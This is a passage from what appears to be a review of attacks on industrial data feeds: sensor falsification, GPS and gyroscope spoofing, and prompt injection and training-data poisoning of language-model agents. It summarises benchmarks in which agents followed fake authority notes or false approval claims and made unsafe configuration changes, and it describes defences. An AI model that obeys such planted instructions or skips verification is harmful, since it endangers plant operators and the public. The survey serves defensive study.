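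More accurate predictions don't necessarily make a better detector either. For HAI, Shi and colleagues added a small component to GDN and trained only that component. This reduced the squared prediction error on normal data by 27%. Average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.45 when they recalculated μ and Σ for the new version, but rose to 0.59 when they kept the old values.

Moving a detector to another plant is likely to be harder still. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a paper on detectors that monitor network traffic, warns that performance can drop substantially on a different system, or on the same one after structural changes. New plants often have too little labelled traffic to train their own detector, so operators may have to reuse one from elsewhere.

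### Flawed scoring rules

Many published scores use a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues showing that point adjustment can inflate scores and distort comparisons.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of moments at random, and an attack lasts 600 moments. The chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. With point adjustment, it would almost certainly get credit for detecting the whole attack, even though it only guessed. The rule has some justification, because an operator may need only one alarm per attack, but it gives too much credit for lucky guesses, especially in long attacks.

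Some recent papers avoid the problem. *PhaseNet++* does not use point adjustment, and *SRLR* reports results with and without it. In SRLR's tests on a power system's frequency control, the adjustment made little difference, raising one weak detector's F1 score from 0.34 to 0.35.

Results also depend on the choice of test data. PhaseNet++ was tested on 2,080 normal windows and 546 windows with attacks (about 21% of the total). If the normal windows came from the seven days without attacks, as the description suggests, the test would miss much of the change that caused so many false alarms in Shi and colleagues' analysis. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that detector rankings can shift substantially with the metric, tuning and evaluation protocol. A small lead on SWaT is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

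### How many alarms are real

Attacks are far rarer in a working plant than in these test sets, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a detector checks once a minute and raises one false alarm per 1,000 checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector gives about 526 false alarms a year. If one 60-minute attack occurs and the detector flags 90% of its minutes, there are 54 true alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

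54 / (54 + 526) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. On test data like SWaT's, with attacks in 12% of samples, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

A control room could probably investigate 526 false alarms a year, which is one or two a day. Keeping the rate that low is harder. When Shi and colleagues tested GDN on HAI, they chose a threshold that should have flagged 0.5% of normal moments, but it flagged 2.19%. At one check a minute, that would be more than 30 false alarms a day.

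Requiring several alarms close together can reduce false alarms. If false alarms in the example were independent, three would fall within five minutes only about once in 300 years, while the attack would almost certainly trigger such a rule within minutes. But false alarms are not independent when the plant's normal behaviour has changed. They then come in long runs, as they did on SWaT, and still trigger the rule.

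### Adversaries who adapt

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2019) tests whether an adversary can hide an attack by also falsifying the readings sent to the detector. On WADI data, falsifying the readings of 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack moments detected from 68% to 12%. Some of the attacks required no knowledge of the detector's internal design and worked against three types of neural network. The researchers also demonstrated the attacks in real time on a physical testbed.

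Replaying old readings increased the number of alarms when the adversary controlled less than 95% of the readings. The detector had learned how sensor readings change together, and an old tank level may not match the current pump flow. A learned detector can therefore catch a partial replay, although a more careful adversary can still evade it.

Erba and colleagues found that the attacks were less effective when the adversary controlled fewer sensors. They note that authenticating all sensor signals would eventually prevent this kind of attack, so better detection is not a substitute for protecting the feeds.

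These results are several years old, but the more recent mixing-plant experiment in the previous section supports them. Its detectors caught almost nothing when the adversary knew them fully. To make detectors more robust, *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) proposes training them on altered versions of SWaT's recorded attacks. This requires labelled attacks, which few plants have, and it may not help against attacks unlike the recorded ones.

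### How sensor fusion works

Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate and gives more weight to those it considers more accurate. A self-driving car, for example, can combine satellite positioning (GPS), motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with lasers and matches them to a map. The usual method is a Kalman filter. It predicts the car's position from its motion, then corrects the prediction with each new reading. In one dimension, the correction is

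x_new = x + K(z − x), with K = P / (P + R),

where x is the predicted position, z is the reading, P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance the filter assigns to the reading. If P is 0.01 and R is 0.04, K is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reading. If the filter becomes less sure of its own prediction and P rises to 0.16, K is 0.8.

Many filters also reject readings that are too far from the prediction. A common test discards a reading if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.84. With the numbers above, and distances in metres, the filter with the smaller P rejects readings more than 0.44 metres from the prediction, while the one with the larger P accepts readings up to 0.88 metres away. A larger P, meaning a less certain prediction, therefore increases both the weight of a false reading and the size of the error the filter will accept.

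Fusion works well when sensors fail independently. If two such sensors are each wrong for one hour in a thousand, both are wrong at the same time for only about one hour in a million. The rest of the time, at least one sensor is right and can help correct the estimate. An adversary can undermine this by falsifying one sensor just when the others are weak.

### Tests on recorded drives

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the fusion software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that already ran taxis in China at the time. They fed it sensor data from a four-minute drive in California and replaced the GPS positions with false ones. For each ten-second stretch, they searched for the false positions that would move the software's position estimate furthest.

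Fusion usually limited the damage. In 76% of the stretches, even the most harmful false positions moved the estimate by less than 0.9 metres, the distance needed to take the car off a local road. In 14%, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. These failures occurred mainly when the filter's estimate and the lidar readings were both relatively uncertain. The filter then relied on GPS, and its estimate moved towards the false position. Eventually the genuine lidar readings were so far from the estimate that the filter's outlier check, meant to remove bad readings, rejected them.

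Tests on clean synthetic data would not have revealed this weakness. When Shen and colleagues repeated the search with noise-free sensors, the estimate never moved by more than 8 centimetres.

They then used six recorded drives to test an adversary who waits for a vulnerable moment. With the settings that worked best for each recording, at least 97% of attempts would have taken the car off the road, and at least 91% would have put it in the wrong lane. When the adversary had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rate was 84% for taking the car off the road and 81% for putting it in the wrong lane.

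These experiments used recordings of completed drives, so no car left the road and nobody broadcast a false signal. The recordings could not show how a car or its passengers would have reacted. Shen and colleagues also tested whether the car's steering in response to the false position would affect the success rates, and found that it changed them by less than 4%. They assumed an adversary who could already control the position that the GPS receiver reported, so the results don't show how difficult it would be to gain that control on a public road.

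### Live tests with drones

In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022), Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues broadcast false GPS signals to commercial drones from DJI and Autel in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable, but taking full control of their movement required carefully adjusting the signals in real time. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a defence that uses fusion. Its receiver combines the Kalman-filter failsafe found in most drones with a module that recovers the genuine satellite signal.

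Han and Kim (2026), in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, are more optimistic about defences against GPS attacks, which they say modern fusion and failsafes detect easily. Both assessments can be right if abrupt changes in position are easy to detect but carefully adjusted ones are not. Han and Kim left GPS working and falsified the readings of the gyroscope, which measures how fast a drone is turning. In seven outdoor flights over four days, they diverted the drone every time into a chosen area with a radius of 10 metres, centred about 52 metres away. None of the drone's failsafes activated.

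GPS did not prevent the diversion because only the gyroscope measures the drone's turning speed directly. The filter can infer a gyroscope error only once the drone has drifted. In simulation, it began to correct false accelerometer readings after 0.14 seconds, but began to correct false gyroscope readings only after 2.5 seconds. Meanwhile, the part of the autopilot that stabilises the drone was acting on the false values. Earlier research by Nashimoto and colleagues found that sensor fusion could suppress false gyroscope readings, but it examined the filter without the controller, which acts before the filter can correct the error.

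In the live flights, the false readings reached the drone through its own telemetry radio, to simulate physical interference with the gyroscope, for instance with sound. The experiment therefore shows what happens once someone has falsified the gyroscope readings, but not whether an outsider could do so precisely enough in flight. Han and Kim describe their results as an upper bound on how well such an adversary could steer a drone.

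The same weakness could affect an AI controller that receives some raw readings alongside a fused estimate. At the invented container terminal, better fusion of the trucks' positions would help little if the planner also used the raw satellite positions. This is an inference from the drone's design, since none of these experiments tested a learned planner.

Fusion can also reduce the influence of a suspicious sensor without determining whether it is compromised. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) compared this approach with switching off suspect sensors in experiments with an inverted pendulum. Switching them off worked significantly better, especially during long attacks.

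## Tests of language-model agents that read operational data

A false number misleads a controller only about the state of the process. At the invented container terminal, a haulier's false bookings can draw cranes to the wrong place, but the planner still follows its usual rules. A language-model agent handling the same bookings would also read the haulier's comment. If the comment looks like an order from the terminal's management, the agent may follow it and do something unrelated to the number of containers.

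*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions in external content that influence an agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. It can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions, manuals, tickets and partners' messages as one sequence of text. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, but this learned tendency can fail. Attackers don't need access to the operator's conversation with the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they only need to place content where the agent will look, such as in an email or a database record.

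The consistency checks from earlier sections are little help here because a shift report does not have to satisfy any equation, unlike the flows in connected pipes, which have to add up.

### False readings and a false note

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested both kinds of falsification on the same simulated power grid. An agent decides whether to approve requests from groups of solar installations to feed more power into a local network, where too much power pushes the voltage above its limit. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They had seven tools, which let them fetch the request, estimate the state of the grid, predict the effect of an approval, list smart meters, read them, try out part of the request and submit a decision.

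The adversary falsified the solar installations' measurements, so the state estimate showed a lower voltage than the real one. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved all 29 unsafe requests. The agents usually compared the estimate with readings from the smart meters, which the adversary could not alter. In 174 decisions on unsafe requests, the agents never caused a violation.

Xia then repeated the test with a note from the aggregator, the company that manages the group of installations, stating that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they illustrate how the two attacks differ. The agents had coped with the false readings by checking them, whereas the note gave them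 a reason not to check.

The tools in this test labelled each piece of data with its origin, which may have encouraged the agents to look for independent evidence. Agents without such labels might check less often.

### Tickets, logs and control-room messages

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) tested agents that run communication networks. In each scenario, an agent received a legitimate task and a ticket, alert, log excerpt, runbook page or chat message, then chose one tool to use. In 80 of the 130 scenarios, the accompanying text contained a malicious instruction. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks, nearly always an unapproved configuration change. Crude instructions to ignore policy worked 67.5% of the time, while more plausible ones, such as those falsely claiming that a manager had already approved the change, worked 97.5% of the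 time.

The tools were mock-ups and the three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a current leading model would probably show much lower rates. Larger systems can also be vulnerable, however. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left misleading entries in a computer system's monitoring data. Agents that read the data then compromised the clusters they were supposed to maintain. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

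*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) placed five agents in a simulated nuclear control room, in roles such as senior operator and safety adviser. An attacker could send up to ten messages per session, posing as a regulator, a manager or a vendor, or speaking through a compromised auxiliary agent. This resembles social engineering more than hiding an instruction in a document. An attack succeeded if the simulator determined from the plant's state that the plant had lost one of six critical safety functions.

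Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, each of which played all five roles. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks ended with the loss of a safety function, depending on the model. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Requiring several different models to agree might therefore help, although an attacker could design messages that work on all of them.

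Replaying recorded attacks probably understates the risk. In a separate experiment, where the attacker wrote new messages in response to each team's behaviour, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions, compared with 11.4% in the replay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 37.5%, compared with 8.7%. The two experiments used different mixes of scenarios, so the attacker's ability to adapt may not explain the whole difference. The plant was a simple text simulator, and none of the four models was its developer's most capable.

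There is less evidence from logistics. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson and Bücheler (2026) tested models that generate safety data sheets, quality records and digital product passports, and found that the success of injections varied significantly between models. A falsified data sheet could matter at a port that stores dangerous goods by their declared properties, but the test covered only documents, not cargo handling. More tests on physical infrastructure may follow. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed that lets operators vary an agent's instructions, tools and environment, but the announcement included no results (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

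### General tests of newer models

General benchmarks cover more capable models, though their tasks involve email, code and web pages rather than pumps and cranes. In a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models, where success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions used different scenarios, so their figures don't measure progress precisely.

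Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results in which attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The lower measured figure suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly. An operator should therefore identify which tasks are most vulnerable, because an average success rate hides the differences between them.

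Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared two results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports Anthropic's own safety tests. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with added safeguards. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but the developer tested its own software, and a browser result is weak evidence of how secure an agent connected to a plant historian would be.

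### A few poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant an instruction before anyone deploys the model. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents are needed to implant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents would make up about one millionth of the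 largest training set. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so adding clean text did not dilute it.

The main experiments implanted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They do not show that an attacker could as easily implant a complicated one, such as recommending the wrong valve only during a flood. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

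The most relevant finding for an operator may be that the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents. A water company might fine-tune a model on years of its own work orders. If contractors can write to that archive, its size offers little protection, so the company would need to control who adds records.

### Defences and adaptive attackers

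The simplest defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. Shayoni and colleagues compared several versions of this with defences that act on the agent's choice of tool:

| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Repeated safety reminders | 21.7% | Not tested |
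| Marking outside text as untrusted | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second model call that doesn't see the outside text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Checking separate approval records | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Marking untrusted text left 1.25% unsafe actions with one model but 48.75% with another, so an operator who changes models would have to repeat the tests.

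These attacks were also fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it. They got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of security.

Narrow permissions don't depend on the model recognising an attack, since an agent cannot use a tool it doesn't have. But Shayoni and colleagues' ban on configuration changes also blocked every legitimate change, and it did not stop the agents from revealing sensitive details of the network's layout. The check against approval records avoided both problems. It scored perfectly largely because attackers in the test could write anything in a ticket but could not alter the approval records. An intruder who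 could alter those records would defeat the check.

Another approach, information-flow control, tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can affect. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's FIDES as an example. The approach should suit an agent that summarises outside documents. It is harder to apply at the terminal, where hauliers' messages are supposed to affect the schedule. The system could let a message change a collection time but never a crane's speed limit, which again relies on narrow permissions.

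Approval records can show that someone authorised an action, but not that the action is physically safe. Xia tested a gate, a separate program that checks each request before the grid carries it out. In a larger test without language models, a gate that used the same falsified state estimate as the requester approved 95% of unsafe requests. Another gate recalculated the voltage from four independent smart meters and tried out part of each request before deciding. It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, but also rejected 22% of safe ones, all close to the voltage limit.

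This gate was also vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who designed their false data around it. They initially got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the gate still predicted the effect of an approval from the solar installations' reported output. After Xia changed it to use the operator's own settings, 20% got through. When applied to the language models' decisions, the gate removed seven violations and added none, but the attackers in that test did not adapt to the agents' checks.

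Xia also gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in 100%. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from requests it had wrongly passed. A compulsory gate still protects against an agent that skips the check, but it does not correct errors in the check itself.

The evidence on human approval is the least direct. Lee and colleagues' control room used a rule-based stand-in for a human approver, and attempts to manipulate the approval step succeeded in one to three of 14 sessions, depending on the model. Real operators might be more suspicious, or they might approve requests out of habit. An approver who sees only the agent's summary would also have difficulty noticing that the agent has followed a false note.

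Using a second language model as a safeguard can make an agent less safe. In one configuration, adding a safety adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate of lost safety functions from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The Haiku adviser approved many requests from false authorities that the other adviser vetoed. Each figure comes from 72 sessions with a single random seed, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

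### Advice and safety decisions

The case for using language models as advisers is fairly strong. Much of the knowledge needed to run a plant is in text. For example, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) describes building maintenance staff who rely on log books, condition reports and work orders and often lack the expertise to resolve faults themselves. Xia's agents also noticed false readings that a simple script accepted, and the 1,500 runs of the main experiment cost $61 in total. An adviser that finds the relevant manual page or points out that two instruments give conflicting readings can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, provided that someone checks its advice before acting.

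An agent with read-only access can still do harm by disclosing sensitive information or by making suggestions that staff copy into a control system without checking. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes language models that write programs for industrial controllers, where injections sometimes introduced unsafe commands. It advises limiting the models to preliminary work that people then review.

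One argument against letting a language model decide whether a process is safe is the damage a single failure could do. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, but still advises against systems where one success could cause irreversible damage. Those failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence if future attacks were a random sample of the same kind, but attackers choose their methods, and a better one may succeed repeatedly.

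Official guidance similarly concludes that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. A conventional interlock that trips at a fixed pressure has no text input, so a false note cannot delay it. Its pressure sensor can still be wrong, but engineers can test the interlock's response at every pressure, whereas they cannot test a language model on every message it might receive.

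## Field measurements of interference with shared signals

Whole industries share the signals from positioning satellites and the radio messages in which ships and aircraft report where they are. A plant operator can inspect and guard its own pressure sensor, but most users have no control over these shared signals. Researchers and authorities have begun to measure how often interference blocks or falsifies them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from real disturbances instead of staged attacks.

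### Satellite positioning, jamming and spoofing

GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which all work on the same principle. Each satellite broadcasts the time and the data needed to compute its own position. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. Leaving small errors aside, the distance to satellite i is

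ρᵢ = ‖sᵢ − p‖ + c·b,

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, p is the receiver's position and b is the error in the receiver's clock. Since p has three coordinates, there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. It obtains the exact time along with its position. Power grids and telephone networks often need only the time.

Jamming overwhelms the satellite signals with strong noise, so the receiver can't compute a position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position or time while appearing to work normally. Both are possible because the genuine signals are extremely weak when they arrive, according to *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025). Jamming and spoofing often occur together. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that a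 jammed receiver loses the true signals, searches for new ones and may then lock onto the stronger imitations.

A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can check whether the measured distances agree. This is the residual test from the section on false measurements, and it also misses false signals that agree with each other. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount δ, only the clock offset b changes. The receiver then reports the right position but the wrong time, so a check on position doesn't protect a power grid that uses the signal as a clock.

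Civil satellite navigation signals long carried no proof of origin because their designers wanted anyone to be able to use them. GPS began as a military project, and its encrypted signals remained reserved for the armed forces. The format of the civil signal is public, so any company can build a receiver, but others can also imitate the signal. Adding authentication later is slow because satellites stay in orbit for many years and existing receivers have to keep working.

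### Broadcasts from ships and aircraft

Ships above 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course by radio. Nearly all commercial aircraft broadcast similar messages about twice a second through a system called ADS-B. Both systems normally get the position from a satellite receiver, and neither authenticates its messages.

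A broadcast can be false because someone has spoofed the satellite signals and the transponder passes on the wrong position, or because someone has falsified the message itself. A digital signature on the message wouldn't correct a spoofed position.

The broadcasts also make interference measurable, since anyone with a radio receiver can record them and look for impossible movements.

### Measurements from aircraft

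Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, used ADS-B to find aircraft whose reported position had suddenly jumped farther than they could have flown. Regular spoofing from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic, began around 9 November 2024, and jamming affected aircraft up to about 250 km away. On one day in March 2025, six spoofing sites in Myanmar each made aircraft appear to fly in circles 60 to 400 metres across. The size and speed of these circles suggest that the transmitters were meant to mislead drones. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, likewise states that civil operators are affected without being the direct target.

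Aircraft reports seem to be a good measure of interference where there is enough traffic. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) compared them with radio noise recorded by satellites over a US missile range during announced GPS interference periods. The two were strongly correlated from day to day (r = 0.895). The method fails where aircraft are scarce. The spoofing near the India–Pakistan border disappeared from Lo and colleagues' data in late April and early May 2025, probably because airlines were avoiding the fighting.

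The number of affected flights depends heavily on who is counting:

- Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization that interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic region between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025).
- RTÉ cites industry data with more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024.
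- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, relays an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.

These figures don't contradict each other, because pilots don't report every disturbance and EASA's figure covers only spoofing. None of them shows how many flights were in danger. EASA says aircraft can operate safely without satellite navigation, although disruptions reduce resilience. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes the interference will continue for the foreseeable future, and lists side effects such as uncoordinated climbs and sideways deviations from the planned route.

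### Measurements from ships

In the largest maritime study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues analysed AIS data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a position as implausible if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier motion predicted it would be. An episode began when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were implausible. They then looked for places where several ships had overlapping episodes, because regional interference shifts the reported positions of many ships at once, while a broken transponder affects only one.

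Raymaker and colleagues found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, but the average was about an hour and three quarters because some lasted more than a day. These totals include faulty equipment and ships that falsified their own positions. After the researchers separated those out, 31 zones remained. Outside reports also document spoofing in 13 of them, and another nine show distinctive patterns that nobody had reported before. The evidence for the remaining nine is only suggestive.

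One of the new zones was in the Gulf of Mexico, where the reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped simultaneously on 31 December 2024. The same jumps appear in public US government data, so an error by the commercial data supplier is unlikely. But both sources record the same ships' broadcasts, so their agreement doesn't establish what caused the jumps. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which also requires several ships to show the same displacement, found recurring events in the Baltic and the Black Sea, which are both on Raymaker and colleagues' map.

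Several other sources each cover a single area. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, cites the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence, which logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels from the first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 to 3 March. Inside GNSS reports that a research team took its own receivers to sea near Kaliningrad. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, combined reports from ships and aircraft with readings from fixed receivers on land. *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (Dagens PS, 2026) includes an interview with the captain of a Baltic cargo ship.

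| Place and time | Source of the data | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, winter 2024–25 | AIS | Median episode of 40 minutes |
| Persian Gulf region, February–March 2026 | AIS-based commercial tracking | Typically three to four hours per event |
| Near Kaliningrad, summer and autumn 2025 | Receivers on a ship | Active for 30 hours in one 48-hour window |
| Off Los Angeles and Long Beach, 29 January 2026 | Ships, aircraft and fixed receivers | About an hour |
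| Between Gdańsk and Gotland, 29 July 2026 | One captain's account | A full day |

The durations aren't strictly comparable. Raymaker and colleagues discarded episodes shorter than 30 minutes, and the Kaliningrad figure measures how long the interference was active, which may be longer than any passing ship experienced it. The Californian event was probably a GPS test, according to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, so ports far from any war can also lose the signal.

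Interference also appears to be growing in the Baltic. A station on the island of Bornholm recorded 11 cases in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 30 in 2026 by August. In the Kaliningrad measurements, the team detected only jamming in 2024, but every event in 2025 combined jamming with spoofing.

For a container terminal, the main gap in this evidence is its coarse resolution. An error of 5 km is larger than most terminals, but an error of 10 metres could put a truck in the wrong lane. Most known spoofing looks crude partly because researchers search for crude errors. Raymaker and colleagues, for example, chose their threshold to avoid false alarms, and say that their results are a lower bound.

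### Groundings, a collision and stopped cranes

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS position had jumped large distances, once to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025) reports that an executive at the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. Raymaker and colleagues add that ships in the same area had shown false tracks in January, along the same latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree (about one metre).

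Interference at that location is therefore well established, but its role in the grounding is only suspected. AIS records show what the ship broadcast but not which instruments the crew relied on. The owner had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The shipping association BIMCO writes that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

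There is weaker evidence that interference caused the collision between the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025. Lloyd's List reports that Front Eagle's AIS had suffered interference more than 24 hours earlier. However, the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement in its preliminary findings and didn't mention interference (see MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025)). Bad GPS data may have added to the crews' workload without causing the accident. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to interference, which together cost nearly $100 million. If he means this collision, he claims more than the ministry's preliminary findings support.

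The clearest evidence that losing position data can stop equipment comes from a port on the US East Coast. In 2014, a GPS disruption lasting more than seven hours stopped two ship-to-shore cranes and degraded two others, a Coast Guard official said in remarks reported by GPS World. Without position data, cranes can't find containers or put them in the right place. RNTF's *GPS Disruption Halts Ports, Endangers Ships* (2015) adds that switching to manual operation takes so long that it effectively shuts a port down.

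### Traffic maps and arrival predictions

Many companies buy processed data, such as a congestion map or a predicted arrival time, instead of collecting positions themselves. These data can be false at the source, as with the cart full of phones described earlier. Ship positions are also deliberately falsified in practice, not only in demonstrations. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions that probably falsified their own AIS positions. The tanker Hyperion, for example, appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route broadcast normal positions.

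A ship that switches off AIS attracts the attention of insurers and ports, so a false position can hide its location better than switching off. It can fool distant regulators and commercial tracking services that can't see the ship. Global Fishing Watch's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes ships that seemed to circle near San Francisco although they were thousands of miles away.

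Arrival predictions that use AIS inherit these errors. There seems to be no well-documented case of someone manipulating a prediction service to disrupt a port, so that threat is still hypothetical. However, buyers of processed data are less likely to notice an error. Lo and colleagues warn that crowd-sourced aircraft data are often aggregated in a way that hides useful details, and an arrival time alone contains even less information about its origin.

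### From a false position to a wrong order

The field data show that false positions are common, but almost never include a learned controller's response to them. The ships in these incidents had human crews, and the accounts of the stopped cranes don't mention learned software. The effect on an AI controller therefore has to be inferred, for example using the hypothetical container terminal.

Suppose a ship is 60 km from its berth and approaching at 20 km/h, so it will arrive in three hours. Interference shifts its satellite position 40 km closer to the port, and its AIS transponder broadcasts the false position. The planner calculates that the ship is 20 km away and will arrive in one hour. It moves two cranes from another ship to the empty berth and sends truck drivers instructions to be there within the hour.

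If the interference ends after 40 minutes, the true position reappears, and the ship is still two hours and 20 minutes away. By then the cranes have moved, the other ship is behind schedule and the trucks are queueing.

A simple check would catch this error, because no ship can move 40 km between two messages. The planner could ignore the new position and keep estimating from the old one, which works well for a few minutes because ships change speed slowly. A gradual error of 5 km would be harder to spot, but it would shift the predicted arrival by only 15 minutes. Buying a second arrival prediction wouldn't help if the supplier used the same AIS messages, because both predictions would give the same wrong time.

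For trucks inside the terminal, small errors matter more. A 15-metre position error might lead the planner to order a container onto a truck that isn't under the crane. A load sensor or camera on the crane could prevent the drop, but the crane would still have to wait.

### Authenticated satellite messages

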